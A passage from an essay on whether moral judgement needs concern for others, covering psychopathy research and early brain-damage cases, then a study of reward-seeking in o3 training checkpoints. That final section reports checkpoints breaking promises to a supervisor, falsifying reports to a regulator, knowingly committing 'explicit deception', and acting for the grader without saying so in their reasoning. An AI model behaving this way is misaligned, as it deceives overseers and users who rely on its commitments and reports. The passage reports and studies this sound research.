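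Failure on new cases would be just as hard to interpret, since the machine might have had too few examples or known too little about the world. If its errors kept shrinking as it got more examples, it would probably be finding a pattern slowly. If they stayed the same however much else it learned, that would favour McDowell's view. A stricter test would remove all evaluative language from the training text and give the machine only neutral descriptions of acts, each labelled "cruel" or "not cruel", so that it had to find the pattern without reading what people feel about cruelty.

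### People who seem not to care

People with psychopathy lack much of the usual concern for others, though they grow up among people who have it. The signs of this personality disorder include shallow emotions, a lack of guilt and empathy, and impulsive and antisocial behaviour. If moral judgement depends on concern for others, people with psychopathy should make poor moral judgements as well as behave badly.

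Early evidence suggested that judging as people do requires caring as people do. *Psychopaths and blame* describes the task that produced this evidence, which psychologists first used with children. A child hears about a pupil who talks in class and another who pulls someone's hair, and says whether each act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking would be all right but pulling hair would not. They treat the rule against talking as a convention, which an authority can change, and the rule against pulling hair as a moral rule, which an authority can't change.

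In the 1990s, the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the task to a small sample of psychopathic offenders. They did not reliably distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Surprisingly, they tended to say that nothing on the list would be acceptable, whoever allowed it. One explanation is that people without empathy don't see a victim's suffering as a reason in itself, so hitting someone and breaking a dress code look to them like the same sort of offence.

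But prisoners who hope for release may call every act wrong to make a good impression, even if they can tell which acts are wrong only because a rule forbids them. In 2012 researchers removed this temptation by giving 109 prisoners a forced choice. They told the prisoners how many acts on a list were considered wrong by other people even without a rule against them, and asked them to pick those acts out. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, although some components of psychopathy did, and so did IQ. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

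This task required the prisoners to predict other people's verdicts, which is close to what a language model does in pretraining. They could have succeeded without agreeing with any of those verdicts.

In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser used sacrifice dilemmas instead. They compared 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions. In a stress test, levels of the hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic men, which fits psychopaths' reputation for flat emotions. Everyone then answered 21 dilemmas. All three groups accepted impersonal harm, such as diverting a trolley, more often than harm that required physical contact, such as pushing a man off a footbridge. The groups' answers did not differ significantly.

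They took this to rule out the strong hypothesis that emotions are necessary for normal judgements of such dilemmas. But the study included 14 psychopathic men, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. In eight of the 11 dilemmas that involved physically harming someone to benefit others, the psychopathic men were on average the most willing to do it, by 20 to 40 percentage points in four of them. However, a 20-point gap in a group of 14 reflects the answers of only about three men.

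Larger samples also show weak links between psychopathy and moral judgment. In *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*, Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017) cite their earlier meta-analysis of 23 studies, which found that psychopathy correlated at 0.10 with measures of how people justify moral decisions and at 0.16 with answers to sacrifice dilemmas. Squared, these correlations mean that psychopathy accounts for 1 percent of the variance in the first and less than 3 percent in the second.

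Marshall and colleagues then tested 191 students. Only one of the ten correlations between psychopathic traits and answers to the dilemmas was significant, and at least one would be significant by chance about 40 percent of the time if the tests were independent. However, the students' answers to different dilemmas agreed poorly. Reliability was 0.43 for the dilemmas with physical contact and 0.34 for those without, lower than for the short moral foundations scales that Haidt criticised. Such low reliability can hide real links between the traits and the answers.

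The findings may depend heavily on which question people are asked. Cima's team asked "Would you do it?", which is about conduct, and treated the answers as moral judgements. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that psychopathic traits are associated with what people say they would choose, but not with what they judge to be right. That makes it harder to explain why Cima's groups gave similar answers to a question about choice. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, American online workers said either whether they found an act acceptable or whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

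On balance, people with little concern for others seem to judge most cases roughly as other people do. This is evidence that concern isn't necessary at the moment of judging. It is weaker evidence that a machine could do without concern altogether, because psychopathic people aren't outsiders in McDowell's sense. They feel pain, they know what it is like to be cheated, and most have at least some of the feelings other people have.

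### Damage early and late in life

People might also need concern for others to learn moral judgement, but need it less once they have learned. Brain injuries offer a way to test this because they happen at different ages. The relevant area is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the bottom and middle of the front of the brain, which helps connect emotions with decisions.

In 1999, neurologists at the University of Iowa described two young adults with prefrontal damage from infancy. A vehicle had hit one of them when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but from age three she hardly responded to scolding or punishment. She later stole from her family, lied constantly and attacked people. The other had an operation for a brain tumour at three months. He became a petty thief who lied often, sometimes for no apparent reason. Neither showed guilt. Both had normal intelligence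 and grew up in stable homes with college-educated parents and well-behaved siblings.

On a test of moral reasoning, the two patients thought about dilemmas mostly in terms of avoiding punishment, a stage that most people leave behind by early adolescence. The same neurologists had studied more than 25 people whose similar damage occurred in adulthood. Those patients also made bad decisions in daily life, but they could still state social rules and solve social problems on paper, and they generally didn't steal or attack people.

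The two patients' results in a gambling game suggest what went wrong. Some decks of cards in the game pay well at once but lose more in the long run. Healthy players gradually come to avoid these decks, and their skin starts to sweat slightly before they choose a risky card. The two patients kept choosing the bad decks and never developed the anticipatory sweating, although a sudden loud noise made them sweat as much as anyone. So they still reacted to bad events but didn't learn to dread the choices that led to those events. Years of scolding would teach a child with this problem very little. The machine counterpart would be a system that receives its reward but can't learn which situations lead to it.

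Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and colleagues at Iowa later tested a larger group. It consisted of eight people with ventromedial damage from the age of 16 or earlier, nine with early damage elsewhere in the brain, six with ventromedial damage from adulthood, and 12 healthy people (Ulu, 2014, *Egocentric, Thief and/or Murderer*). Participants answered yes-or-no questions about 50 short scenarios, some of which asked whether they would break a moral rule for personal gain, for instance by lying on a tax return or harming an annoying boss (Riehl, 2014, *Arrested development*).

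The people with early ventromedial damage said yes to such acts significantly more often than every other group. Those injured before age five said yes most often, followed by those injured at school age. People injured as adults rarely said yes, much like healthy people. This reverses the usual pattern, in which younger brains recover better.

The early-damage group answered like everybody else when asked whether to tell a lie to save others from physical harm, so they seem to have understood that other people's welfare matters. Their answers differed when other people's welfare conflicted with their own interests. The researchers also reanalysed data from an earlier study and found that psychopathic criminals, too, were more willing than other criminals to break moral rules for their own benefit. Cima's team had looked for such a difference in its own sample and found none.

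Brain damage in adulthood also affects moral judgment. In earlier research, patients injured as adults were more willing than healthy people to push the man off the footbridge, or to do other horrible things for a greater good. Someone can therefore learn the ordinary rules and retain them after the injury, but still judge differently when a strong feeling would normally oppose doing harm for a greater good.

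These results suggest that emotion matters for acquiring moral judgement as well as for acting on it, but they come from very few patients. In 1999 the neurologists knew of only two other recorded cases of such early damage, and the later study had eight patients, some of whom may have been among the earlier cases. Prefrontal damage also impairs abilities other than emotion. Both of the 1999 patients did badly on a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead but no concern for others. They may have had trouble learning from any kind of feedback, most noticeably moral feedback.

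The patients had heard as much about right and wrong as their siblings had, so ordinary moral talk wasn't enough for them. It might still be enough for a language model, which is trained on thousands of times as many words as a child hears and learns from them in a different way. If the injured children failed because they couldn't learn from punishment, we can infer little from their failure about a system that can learn moral verdicts without punishment.

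### Breaking a promise for the grader

Developers can't infer a model's motives from its good behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often scores the model's outputs to determine the reward. A model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave the same way.

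*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behavior changed too. They used checkpoints, or saved versions, from early and late in a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

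The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on thousands of artificial memos, news articles and research papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate. The researchers used documents rather than stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

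It was important that the grader's preferences conflict with the leadership's. In earlier trials, models that learned what one authority wanted often assumed that the others wanted it too, so a model that did what the grader rewarded could have been trying to please its developers.

The main test of honesty resembles Ross's case without the accident. The model has a programming task and must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool. It then turns out that it can't complete the task without the tool. The copies broke the promise this often:

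| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint followed the grader, breaking promises when the leadership wanted honesty and keeping them when the leadership wanted the task done. In a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator, changing the belief again had a small effect at the early checkpoint and a large effect at the late one.

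In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code and called what it was about to do "explicit deception". It then made the promise and broke it. The transcript shows that a model can recognise a broken promise as deception and still go ahead, but the researchers picked it as a striking example, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

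*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, gives a simpler example. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

Experiments with harmless programming style choices support the claim that this tendency grew with training. The copies learned, for instance, that the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones. Averaged over 14 tests, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one, whichever authority was on the other side. When the documents gave users and the leadership opposing preferences, with no grader involved, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little during training, so it hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general.

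To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. In most tests the method correctly identified whom the version had been trained to please. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. The researchers also applied the method to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, and its choices moved towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points before it learned to cheat.

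The evidence comes from one training run, mostly short programming tasks, and checkpoints without the safety training that developers normally add. Both sets of documents also had the side effect of making promise-breaking much rarer at the early checkpoint, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it was given any documents, so the belief in a ruthless grader mostly left its behaviour as it was, while the belief that honesty is rewarded changed it.

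The researchers also didn't ask the models whether breaking such a promise is wrong, so they didn't directly measure the gap between what a model says is right and what it does. To measure that gap, they would need to record how often a model says that someone in its position ought to keep the promise, and how often the same model keeps it in the same case. For example, a model that said so 95 percent of the time and kept its promise 13 percent of the time would have a gap of 82 percentage points.

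Reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable substitute. In tests designed to reveal an interest in the grader, the early and late checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of transcripts, a model took such actions without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

Like the psychopathic offenders, the late checkpoint apparently knew what a promise was and broke it anyway. But the offenders seem to lack a concern that other people have, while the checkpoint had acquired a strong motive from its training. Rewarding promise-keeping would probably make the model keep more promises, but the model might learn only that graders currently like honesty. A developer who tested the late checkpoint after it had formed that belief would have seen it keep its word 91 percent of the time.

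Approval also matters to people, and on Byrnes's account much of human morality grows out of a drive for it, so a machine that responds to approval isn't necessarily unlike us. But most people would think less of someone whose honesty fell from 91 to 13 percent when their boss's preferences changed. A machine may not need sympathy or guilt to act on its moral verdicts, but it needs some motive that lasts when what it expects to be rewarded for changes. Højmark and colleagues' method could test for such a motive. If a developer trained a model to keep promises for their own sake, its conduct should stay nearly the same whichever set of documents it was given.
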